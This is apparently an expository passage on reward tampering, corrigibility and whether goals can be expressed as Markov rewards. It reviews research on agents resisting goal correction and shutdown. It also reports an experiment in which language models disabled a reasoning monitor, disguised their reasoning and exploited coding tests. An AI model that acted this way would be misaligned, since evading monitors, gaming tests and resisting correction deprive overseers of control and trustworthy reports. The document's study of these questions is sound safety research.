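One way to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper is to draw a diagram of what causes what. However capable the agent becomes, it can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to the reward it is maximising. Such a chain doesn't guarantee an incentive, so the method can show that a design removes a reason to tamper, but it can't prove that an agent will tamper.

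Their remedy for tampering with the reward function is current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to Schmidhuber. An ordinary agent planning at step k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later steps t, where Sₜ is the state at step t and Θₜ represents the reward function in force at that step. The remedy replaces Θₜ with Θₖ, the reward function in force when the agent makes its plan. The agent then cannot raise its score by changing the reward function, because it still scores its plan with the old one.

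They illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent changes the function so that it rewards both, and then collects both.

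An agent that optimises the current reward function does not do this, but its behaviour depends on how it predicts its own later actions. If it plans for changes to the reward function, it predicts that after meeting the user it would start collecting diamonds, which its present function does not reward. It therefore avoids the user, leaves the tiles alone and gathers rocks. If it does not plan for such changes, it plans as if it will always follow its present function. Meeting the user then makes no difference to its plans, so it does not go out of its way to avoid the user. The user corrects the reward function, and the agent gathers diamonds as intended.

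The agent that plans for changes to its reward function is the same as the realistic agent, and the one that does not plan for them makes the same assumption as the ignorant agent. The second agent's indifference to changes could let a rover wreck its own computer, but it also allows the user to correct a mistake. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it.

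Designers may make this choice without noticing. Some versions of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm that estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, may naturally plan for changes, while Q-learning, which uses the best available next action, may ignore them. An agent that ignores changes can also waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds.

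The result for the planning agent requires three assumptions:

- The reward function has no direct effect on the world.
- The reward function carries no information about what will happen in the world.
- The reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent will have.

The agent that ignores changes does not need the assumption about information. Two of Omohundro's exceptions break the other assumptions. In one, an agent adds a desire for revenge so that its opponent can see it, which means its utility function affects the world. In the other, an agent wants its stored utility function to read zero, so its goal is about the function itself. The revenge case could matter in practice if AI systems ever negotiate with others that can inspect their goals.

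Optimising the current reward function does not prevent input tampering. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, and its current reward function rewards it for them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues adapt Hibbard's idea by computing the reward from the agent's belief state, the internal summary of its history that it uses to make predictions. The agent's view is clear at the start and can become clear again later, so keeping track of where the diamonds really are helps a model predict future observations.

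Using beliefs in this way creates a new problem, because different models can represent the same belief differently. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possible states as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would then reward the opposite behaviour. Only an agent that plans for this has a reason to prevent changes to its predictive model, even changes that would improve it, unless the reward function changes to match. With either kind of agent, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

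An agent with belief-based rewards that does not plan for changes to its goal has no incentive for either kind of tampering, as long as the assumptions hold. This is a serious reply to the claim that every sufficiently capable reward maximiser will seize its reward. It does not depend on keeping the agent away from the equipment, because the agent would gain nothing by tampering with it. But the reply covers only agents that actually optimise what the design specifies, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave open how to write a good reward function.

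### The price is resistance to correction

A realistic agent rejects a correction from its designers for the same reason that it rejects "return 1". Suppose the designers of a chess agent mistakenly gave it the goal of capturing pieces, and it earns a reward of 0.8 per step. They now want to change its goal to winning, but playing to win would earn only 0.3 per step by the old standard. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent values keeping the old goal at 8 and accepting the new one at 3. It will therefore give up any amount of reward below 5 to prevent the update, even if it understands that its designers made a mistake, because its calculation doesn't take their opinion into account.

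Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They add that if an agent's utility function changes as it learns what its designers want, a realistic agent will want to stop the learning and keep its current function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that such an agent treats the people who set and enforce its goal as another part of the environment to shape.

An agent can also become hard to correct without resisting correction. Exploration usually lowers an agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) concludes that even when an agent's changes to itself seem rational, the usual guarantees of learning survive only if there is a limit on the capacity of the predictors it can reach through those changes, that is, on how flexibly they can fit data. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property,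 Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to correction, arguing that if an agent's capacity grows without limit, a finite amount of corrective feedback may no longer generalise to new cases. Preserving the goal therefore does not guarantee that the agent can still learn from its designers.

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. Under their conditions, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not prevent or provoke the request, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies these conditions only in specified circumstances. It also drops the rule against provoking a request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. These changes make the conditions more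 reasonable, but the agent still has an incentive to block requests in the circumstances where the conditions apply.

An agent can plan for corrections without resisting them if its behaviour can't influence its reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe an agent that optimises the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the function to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It gains nothing by avoiding the user, because this would not change what would have happened under the harmless policy. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made if it had followed that policy. Agents that learn their goal by treating reward as evidence can also ignore corrections, if they judge them uninformative.

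### Goals that accept correction

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all of Soares's conditions in every environment with the following three features. The agent can shut itself down, after which it receives 0 forever, it can replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice the normal maximum, and the reward function mistakenly gives some catastrophic states a positive reward.

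An agent has a reason to replace its rewards only if it counts the replacement rewards when judging the future. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function therefore avoids this part of the problem, but it can still prefer staying in a catastrophic state to shutting down. If the state gives a reward of 0.1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, staying in it indefinitely is worth 1, while shutting down is worth 0.

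Nayebi's remedy is to give the agent five separate utilities in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do its task. They are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for failure at a higher priority. Nayebi proves that the agent always waits in a one-round game where it can act, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. This result follows largely from the definition of the highest-priority utility, which gives +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative.

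A further theorem, more useful in practice, covers many rounds and limits the probability of a violation when the agent has learned the five utilities with small errors. The main difficulty is then learning them accurately. Nayebi also shows that corrigibility alone does not make an agent beneficial, since an agent can obey every request to shut down and still do more harm than good.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, turns almost any goal into a version that accepts updates. In Hudson's example, a robot on its way to a target has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 if the robot refuses all requests and 5 if it accepts them, while pressing the button first is worth 9 because of the detour. The robot will go straight and refuse. If its designers forbid refusal,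 it will press the button. If they reward it enough for accepting shutdown, it will stay near the tile to trigger requests.

Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so that it has no reason to block them in other ways. It then scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates, whether or not the agent does refuse. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting scores 10.1, going straight and refusing scores 10, and pressing the button first scores at most 9.1. The agent maximises only this immediate score, which a later shutdown or new goal doesn't lower. It therefore still chooses actions by their value for its present goal, but has no incentive to preserve that goal.

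Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal performs as well as one with the original goal until someone requests an update, and that no other corrigible goal does better, judged by the original goal. The proofs assume that the original goal assigns no value to its own preservation, and that an action has the same effects on the world whichever of the two goals the agent has.

Another theorem concerns agents that also let people interrupt an action halfway through. If such an agent has a rich enough set of actions, the score its goal assigns can depend only on the present situation and the chosen action, not on what actually follows. In Hudson's construction, consequences affect the score only through the prediction used to produce it. The agent receives this score after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering would come too late to raise it.

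Hudson also tested the idea by giving three language models coding tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models learned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When their stated goal was to pass the tests and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still exploited the tests about 90% of the time, as expected, because the transformation leaves the original task unchanged. The experiment shows that models can follow such a goal when a prompt describes it, but it does not test whether training can instil one.

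The transformation does not discourage an agent from blocking updates in ways that leave it no worse off, so designers have to make sure that interfering with the update channel always carries some penalty. An agent can also do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. Because it accepts any update that arrives through the approved channel, whoever controls the channel can replace a good goal with a bad one.

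## The case that every rational goal can be written as a reward

Even if nobody tampers with anything and the agent maximises exactly what its designers intended, it is still an open question whether a stream of single numbers can express what they want. Defenders of the reward hypothesis say it can, as long as the goal meets certain consistency conditions. Bowling and colleagues state these conditions exactly, so anyone who doubts the hypothesis for a particular goal can find out which condition the goal breaks. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that Bowling and colleagues have settled the hypothesis on its own terms.

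Their argument first turns preferences into a utility function, using a theorem from the 1940s, and then turns the utility function into rewards.

### From preferences to utilities

Take a delivery robot with three possible outcomes: the parcel arrives on time, arrives late or gets lost. A designer who ranks them in that order has not yet given the robot enough information to choose a route. Is a certain late delivery better than an even chance of "on time" and "lost"? The ranking can't settle this, because it leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore began with preferences between gambles, and set four conditions on them:

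- Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or finds them equally good. If one route risks a scratched parcel and another risks a delay, "I don't mind which" is an acceptable answer, but "I can't compare them" is not.
- Transitivity: if "on time" is better than "late", and "late" is better than "lost", then "on time" is better than "lost".
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third outcome, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Suppose one coin gives "on time" for heads and "lost" for tails, and an equally weighted coin gives "late" for heads and "lost" for tails. The designer must prefer the first coin, however likely heads is.
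- Continuity: if one outcome lies between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it. For example, there must be some chance of "on time", with "lost" as the alternative, that the designer would just accept in place of a certain late delivery.

Independence is the least obvious of the four axioms. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* defends it with a case in which the coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If it landed tails, the choice between coins makes no difference. If it landed heads, the designer is better off with the coin that gives "on time", so the other coin is never the better choice.

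The conditions let the designer build a utility function. The designer gives "on time" a utility of 1 and "lost" a utility of 0. If a guaranteed late delivery is exactly as good to the designer as a 70% chance of "on time" and a 30% chance of "lost", "late" gets 0.7. Suppose a route has an even chance of "on time" and "late". By independence, the designer can replace "late" with the equally good gamble. The route is then as good as an 85% chance of "on time" and a 15% chance of "lost", since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. This is also the average of the two utilities, 1 and 0.7. Any gamble reduces in the same way to a chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, so its utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

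According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences meet the four conditions exactly when ranking gambles by the expected value of some utility function reproduces them. The preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Replacing the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0 with 5, 2 and −5 changes none of the robot's choices.

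A designer who maximises average utility can still avoid risk. Someone who hates losing parcels might give "late" a utility of 0.95, and would then choose a certain late delivery over a route with a 10% chance of losing the parcel, since that route is worth only 0.9. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer proposed in the 1700s that people maximise expected utility rather than expected money. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a forerunner of the reward hypothesis.

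The freedom to rescale rewards is also relevant to the complaint that a number is too simple to contain a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* agrees that a utility of 4.3 or a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. It compares rewards to expressions in a language, which get their meaning from the preferences they represent. On this view, a designer can write down a reward function without believing that the goal is a quantity, as long as the numbers put the available behaviours in the right order.

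### Ringing a bell once

Bowling and colleagues apply the theorem to preferences between gambles over histories. These preferences are defined without reference to any particular environment. The environment limits which histories the agent can bring about, and the agent has to work out how to get a good one.

Once each history has a utility, the agent's reward at each step can be the change in utility, as in the conversion described earlier. The reward for a step t after a history h is then u(h·t) − u(h).

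For example, suppose the goal is to ring a bell exactly once. A history has a utility of 1 if it contains exactly one ring and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Action | Rings so far | Utility of the history | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Ring | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Wait | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Ring | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | Ring | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0, which is correct for an agent that has rung three times. An agent that stopped after step 3 would have a total of 1.

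This construction makes the reward hypothesis true of every goal that meets the four conditions. But ringing the bell can earn +1, −1 or 0, depending on how many times the agent has rung it before. If the bell looks the same each time, these rewards can't be Markov, meaning that they can't depend only on the current observation and action. Remembering the number of rings is easy, but other goals may require remembering the entire past. Most learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, so the harder problem is to find out which goals can be written as one.

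### Goals that can ignore the past

Two earlier papers supplied most of the answer. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) showed that rational preferences don't always fit the usual setup, in which a single fixed discount factor applies at every step. In Pitis's counterexample, an agent walks forever beside a cliff on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back.

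Pitis also assigns reasonable-looking utilities to several routes that eventually descend to the low path. Together, these utilities determine what the reward for each step would have to be. At a discount factor of 0.9, those rewards imply that staying on the high path is worth −30 and staying on the middle path is worth −20. Both values are wrong, and they wrongly rank the middle path above the high path. No other fixed discount factor below 1 solves the problem as long as the agent's state records only which path it is on.

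Pitis concludes that the discount should depend on the situation and the action. The argument uses seven axioms. Four are versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the other three concern planning:

- If two policies would lead to exactly the same behaviour from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them.
- If the agent prefers one plan for what to do after an action, it still prefers that plan once it has taken the action.
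- What the agent does in the very distant future makes almost no difference to the value of a policy.

The resulting discount can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent still discounts in the long run. Some economists had ruled this out by imagining the same step repeated forever, which would make the value grow without limit. Pitis replies that an agent doesn't need preferences about impossible sequences. For example, a chess player never has to evaluate a game in which White moves the same pawn to e4 on every turn.

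For any fixed discount below 1, Pitis can still construct a reward function that makes the best policy optimal and gives it the correct value. However, this reward function may rank the other policies incorrectly, as in the cliff example. A fixed discount is therefore enough to express a goal in the optimality sense defined earlier, but not in the ranking sense. An agent that never finds the best policy could then prefer the worse of two suboptimal policies.

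In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar result by adding just one condition, memorylessness, to the original four. A designer's preferences are memoryless if how the agent reached a state doesn't affect which future the designer prefers from there.

The proof relies on the fact that utilities are unique up to scale and shift. Consider all the futures h that could follow a step t. One way to rank them is by u(h), their utility on their own. Another is by u(t·h), their utility with t placed in front. Memorylessness means that the two rankings agree on every gamble, so the two utility functions can differ only by a shift and a positive scale:

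u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h).

The shift r(t) is the reward for the step, and the scale m(t) multiplies all later rewards. The designer therefore needs two numbers for each possible step instead of one for each possible history.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also examine two stricter conditions.

| Condition added to the original four | What it requires | Utility of a history |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing more | Any number for each whole history |
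| Memorylessness | The past does not affect which future is better | Rewards, with a positive multiplier on what follows each step |
| Additivity | The past does not affect which future is better or by how much | A plain sum of rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | The value of the last state minus the value of the first |

Chess, tennis and freestyle swimming fit the last row because only the result counts, but gymnastics and diving do not, because the judges score the whole performance. Additivity is the condition for adding up rewards with no discount. It conveniently lets an agent improve one part of its behaviour without considering the rest, but a designer may not want to accept additivity for every task.

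### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues combine these results into a single theorem. They use general histories instead of states and replace the extra conditions with a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. This axiom lets each observation-action pair t have its own discount γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t), and this factor must be the same for every pair of futures. The difference can stay the same, shrink or vanish, but it cannot grow or change sign.

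The axiom has to express this without using utilities, since it is supposed to be a condition on preferences. It does so with two gambles. For all futures A and B, the designer must be indifferent between

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), or else B, and
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), or else A.

If γ is 1, each gamble is a fair coin toss between futures A and B, with t happening before exactly one of them. The designer must not care which future is delayed, even if A is much better than B.

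If γ is 0.5, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and the step t is worth 1. Then t followed by A is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and t followed by B is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the difference between the two options shrinks from 6 to 3. The first gamble is worth (2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 4, and the second is worth (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 10. Both equal 5⅓, as the axiom requires.

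The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences meet all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where the empty history has a utility of 0 and the expected value of u ranks every gamble correctly. Applying the formula repeatedly to a three-step history gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). This is the ordinary return, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

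The proof is short. The first four axioms provide a utility function, and the freedom to shift it allows the empty history to have a utility of 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the one-step history t. Then apply the fifth axiom with any history h as A and the empty history as B. Since the two gambles have equal utility,

[u(t·h) + γ(t) · 0]/(1 + γ(t)) = [r(t) + γ(t)u(h)]/(1 + γ(t)).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives the formula. Conversely, rearranging the formula shows that any Markov reward with such a discount produces preferences that satisfy the fifth axiom.

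In this theorem the goal determines the discount, γ, whereas engineers usually choose it, often to make learning easier. If the preferences never give less weight to later differences, γ is 1, which gives a plain sum of rewards and also covers comparisons of average reward. A constant γ below 1 gives standard discounting. A γ of 0 marks the end of an episode, because nothing after that step matters. The rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor, so doubling them all leaves the goal unchanged, but adding a constant to each one can change it.

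The theorem is about finite histories, but many agents run indefinitely. Bowling and colleagues therefore count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point on, the histories it produces are always at least as good. Suppose that, with no discounting, one policy earns 5 at once and then nothing, while another earns 1 at every step. The first is ahead for four steps, they are level at the fifth, and the second is ahead from then on, so the second is better. This rule does not rank two policies that keep overtaking each other. David Abel, who worked on the theorem, is also the first author of *The syntax and semantics of goals*, which describes the rule as natural but only one choice among several. A different rule could lead to different axioms.

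### Why the bell needs a counter

Ringing the bell exactly once satisfies the first four axioms, because it has a utility function, but it fails the fifth. One ring has a utility of 1, so r(ring) = 1. Two rings have a utility of 0. The formula then requires

0 = 1 + γ(ring) × 1,

so γ(ring) would have to be −1, which the axiom does not allow. At the start, ringing is better than doing nothing. After one ring, doing nothing is better than ringing. The first ring has reversed the preference, and a discount between 0 and 1 can't do that.

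Allowing negative discounts wouldn't help either. With γ = −1, any odd number of rings would have a utility of 1, as though the agent had succeeded. For three rings, the calculation is 1 − 0 = 1.

Adding a counter to the state does work. The counter needs only three values: no rings, one ring, and two or more. Ringing when the counter is at zero and ringing when it is at one are now different steps, so they can have different rewards. The first gets +1, the second −1, and everything else 0, with γ = 1 throughout. These are the same rewards as in the table, but each now depends only on the current state and action.

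Pitis gives a general way to work out what the state must record. Two histories can share a state if they end in the same place and the designer has the same preferences about what should happen next. In the bell example, every history falls into one of three groups: the agent should ring once more, it should not ring again, or it has already failed and nothing it does next matters. Other goals may need infinitely many groups. If the agent had to ring as many times as a light had flashed, it would have to track the difference between the two counts, which could grow without limit.

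The repair has a technical difficulty. The fifth axiom covers every sequence of steps, including impossible ones in which the agent rings twice while the counter stays at zero, and the original goal doesn't specify how good these are. Bowling and colleagues suggest that a modified axiom could cover only the sequences the counter can produce, though they don't work it out in full. The difficulty has no practical effect in this example, because the bell's reward function gives the right total for every sequence that can occur.

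The bell is one example of a more general problem. Abel and colleagues proved that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward expresses the task. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that such a task may need a richer state, but a critic can object that this changes the description of the agent's situation to make the reward fit. Both are right about the bell, because no Markov reward expresses that task until the state includes the counter, and then a simple one does.

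### Whose history counts

The theorem requires preferences over histories, but the designer and the agent may observe different things. For example, if a cleaning robot can't see behind the oven, a history in which the floor there is clean may look identical to the robot to one in which it is filthy. A subjective goal, which concerns only the robot's own observations and actions, can't distinguish the two.

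In the objective case, the preferences are the designer's and concern what the designer observes. A designer who checks behind the oven can prefer the first history to the second. The theorem still applies, now to the designer's histories, and the designer has to send the rewards to the agent. Bowling and colleagues have the designer apply the discount before sending them. If three successive steps each earn 10 and the discount is 0.9, the agent receives 10, 9 and 8.1, and adds them up without discounting them again.

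The objective case is closer to how people use reinforcement learning, and it makes the result more general, because the goal no longer has to be about the agent's inputs. It also lets the designer handle part of the memory. For example, the designer can count the bell's rings and send +1 for the first and −1 for the second. The agent still has to remember whether the bell has rung to act well. The theorem guarantees that suitable rewards exist, but it doesn't cover whether they reach the agent intact or what the agent does with them.

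Bowling and colleagues also provide an algorithm for finding the numbers from preferences that meet the five axioms. It works as follows:

1. List the empty history, every one-step history, and every two-step history that repeats a single step.
2. Sort them from worst to best by asking for comparisons.
3. For each one, search for the gamble between the best and the worst that is exactly as good. The probability of the best gives its position on a scale from 0 to 1.
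4. Subtract the position of the empty history from all the others, so that the empty history has a utility of 0.
5. Use the utility of each one-step history as the reward for that step, and work out the discount from the two-step history.

The recursion gives the discount as γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. Suppose the empty history is at 0.4 on the scale, a step t is at 0.6, and t repeated is at 0.7. Subtracting 0.4 gives t a utility of 0.2 and t repeated a utility of 0.3. The reward for t is therefore 0.2, and the discount is 0.3/0.2 − 1 = 0.5. If a step has a reward of 0, the formula divides by zero, so the designer has to find the discount by comparing longer histories.

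With ten possible observations and five actions there are 50 kinds of step, so the designer has to place only 101 histories on the scale, however long the agent will run. This is much less work than ranking whole histories. But the algorithm assumes the five axioms hold and never examines a history longer than two steps. It would return a discount of −1 for the bell, which at least shows that something is wrong, but it could miss a goal that first violates the axioms at the third step. The questions may also be hard to answer, because few people know how good it is to see one particular camera image and turn left, compared with a gamble on two other such steps.

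### Expressing goals and producing intelligence

The theorem concerns what rewards can express. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton defend the separate and bolder claim that maximising a reward can produce intelligence.

One of their examples is a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger. To do this well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Nobody has to give the squirrel a separate goal for perception, memory or social intelligence, because all of these help it get food in a complicated world.

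Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward may not matter much. An agent that received +1 for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. They conjecture that agents which learn by trial and error would acquire such abilities in practice if they were powerful enough and their environment were rich enough. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to balance attack and defence, although its designers rewarded neither separately. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that Go is much simpler than the natural world, and they do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need. A lecture at McGill University presents their paper as a thought experiment.

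Neither hypothesis implies the other. Every rational goal could have a matching reward even if no practical learner became intelligent by maximising one, and a reward for collecting pebbles could be enough to produce intelligence even if many human goals had no matching reward. The bolder claim also gives little reassurance about control. If almost any reward leads to intelligence in a rich environment, as the pebble example suggests, then an agent's intelligence is no sign that its reward matches what anybody wanted.

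### What if people are irrational?

One objection to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is that people violate them in many ways, as Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others have documented. If "all of what we mean by goals" includes human goals, a theorem that covers only consistent preferences seems to leave out the most important cases.

Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it well. A chess player who blunders still wants to win, and the blunder doesn't show that winning can't be written as a reward. Pitis similarly regards violations of rationality as a necessary result of limited minds. On this view, the axioms describe how an ideally consistent agent would rank its options, and people's failure to rank theirs that way doesn't refute the axioms.

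The reply works well when there is a clear goal behind the mistakes. It is weaker when the preferences themselves are inconsistent. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a person would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but when the hundredth day comes, the same person would rather take the $100 than wait another day for the $110. The person's real goal might be to get more money by waiting, with impatience as the mistake, or the person might value immediate money more and have misjudged this in advance. A designer could write a reward for either goal, but would first have to choose between them, and the theorem provides no way to do so. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their proof presumes people can express their goals rationally, even if they don't always act on them rationally.

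## The case that many goals cannot be written as a reward

By the Markov Reward Theorem, a goal that breaks any of five axioms has no Markov reward. Critics have found many such goals, including ringing a bell exactly once and some that people clearly want machines to pursue. Defenders of the reward hypothesis usually reply that a fuller description of the agent's situation solves the problem, or that the preference isn't really a goal. How well these replies work depends on which axiom the goal breaks.

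### A different action in each state

Abel and colleagues study an agent in an environment with a fixed, finite set of states. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies that may leave some unranked, and a similar ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. A trajectory ranking can express tasks such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point within twenty". A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies, and no others, have the highest expected return.

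The proof that Markov rewards cannot express every task uses one small example, which works for all three kinds of task. There are two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. Either action moves the agent to the other state. Policy 12 takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and the other policies are named in the same way. Alice wants the agent to take a different action in each state, so she accepts 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22.

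The return of each policy is what it earns on the left plus what it earns on the right. The two acceptable policies together take each action once in each state, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore

V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22),

where V is the expected return. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, the returns of the other two must add up to twice that amount. Neither can exceed the maximum, so both must equal it, and all four policies are optimal. The equation also shows that no reward can put both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, even if the acceptable policies don't have to tie.

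Alice can't solve the problem by choosing a different discount or changing where the actions lead. Abel and colleagues' proof covers those cases too, because under a Markov reward an action that is optimal in one state stays optimal whichever optimal action the agent takes in the other state. So if both actions are optimal in both states, every combination of them is optimal too.

Some more tasks can be written as a reward if the acceptable policies don't have to tie. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except 22. If 11, 12 and 21 must all tie for the highest return, the equation forces 22 to tie with them. But if they only have to beat 22, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 is enough. With a discount of 0.9 and a start on the left, the returns are 10 for policy 11, 5.26 for 12, 4.74 for 21 and 0 for 22.

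Their other counterexample involves a state that the agent never reaches. Suppose action 2 keeps the agent on the left, and Alice accepts only policy 21. Policies 21 and 22 differ only in the action they choose on the right, which the agent never reaches under either policy, so every reward gives them the same return.

### How common are such tasks?

Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that there isn't one. For a set of acceptable policies, it has four steps:

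1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often it takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts multiplied by the rewards, so each requirement that two policies tie or that one beats another is a linear equation or inequality.
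4. Use linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, to look for rewards that put every acceptable policy above the fringe. If there are none, no Markov reward expresses the task.

The algorithm can ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe. A series of improvements, each in a single state, can turn any suboptimal policy into an optimal one. If an unacceptable policy were optimal, a series of improvements from an acceptable policy would have to pass through the fringe, which is impossible because returns are lower there. The optimal policies are therefore acceptable. Any series of improvements from an unacceptable policy to an optimal one must pass through the fringe, so no unacceptable policy can have a higher return than every policy in the fringe.

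The running time grows polynomially with the length of the task description, but that description can be very long. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are about 10¹² deterministic policies, too many for anyone to rank.

Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how many tasks a reward can express. For each data point they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, typically in environments with four states and three actions. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of the environment, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed as a reward. More tasks could be expressed when the acceptable policies did not have to tie. The clearest trend was that fewer tasks could be expressed when the acceptable policies differed more. This fits the two-state example,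 where the two acceptable policies disagree in every state.

The experiment shows that these tasks are not rare, but not how often engineers will meet them, because people don't choose tasks at random. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they used.

### Repairing the reward with memory

Bowling and colleagues reply to both counterexamples. When the second state is unreachable, policies 21 and 22 produce identical histories, so a goal that compares histories cannot favour either. Alice's preference is therefore not a goal on their definition. This reply is convincing if she cares only about what happens in this environment. If she plans to move the agent to a place where it will reach the second state, her preference makes sense, but she should include that place in the description of the task.

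The task of taking different actions breaks the fifth axiom, as the bell does, because the first action can reverse Alice's preference about the second. She prefers action 2 on the right if the agent took action 1 on the left, but action 1 if it took action 2. If the state records the agent's last action, Alice can write the task as a reward of 1 whenever the next action is different. At a discount of 0.9, policies 12 and 21 each earn 9 in total, while 11 and 22 earn nothing.

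A reward machine is a small automaton that adds memory in a systematic way. It changes its internal state when certain events happen, and each internal state can have its own reward function. In the "Office World" example in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an agent earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for three sub-tasks, but only if it completes them in the right order. The machine records which sub-task comes next. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so that standard learning algorithms work. The paper also extends them to noisy rewards, since an ordinary reward machine can only output fixed numbers.

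Ordinary reward machines have a finite number of internal states, so they cannot count without limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) removes this restriction by letting the machine store variables. The machine can then require an agent to move south as far as it moved north, however far that was. The agent also sees the machine's internal state. Otherwise, the same action in the same place could earn different rewards for no reason the agent could detect. In the paper's experiments, agents with this information learned history-dependent tasks more effectively than agents without it.

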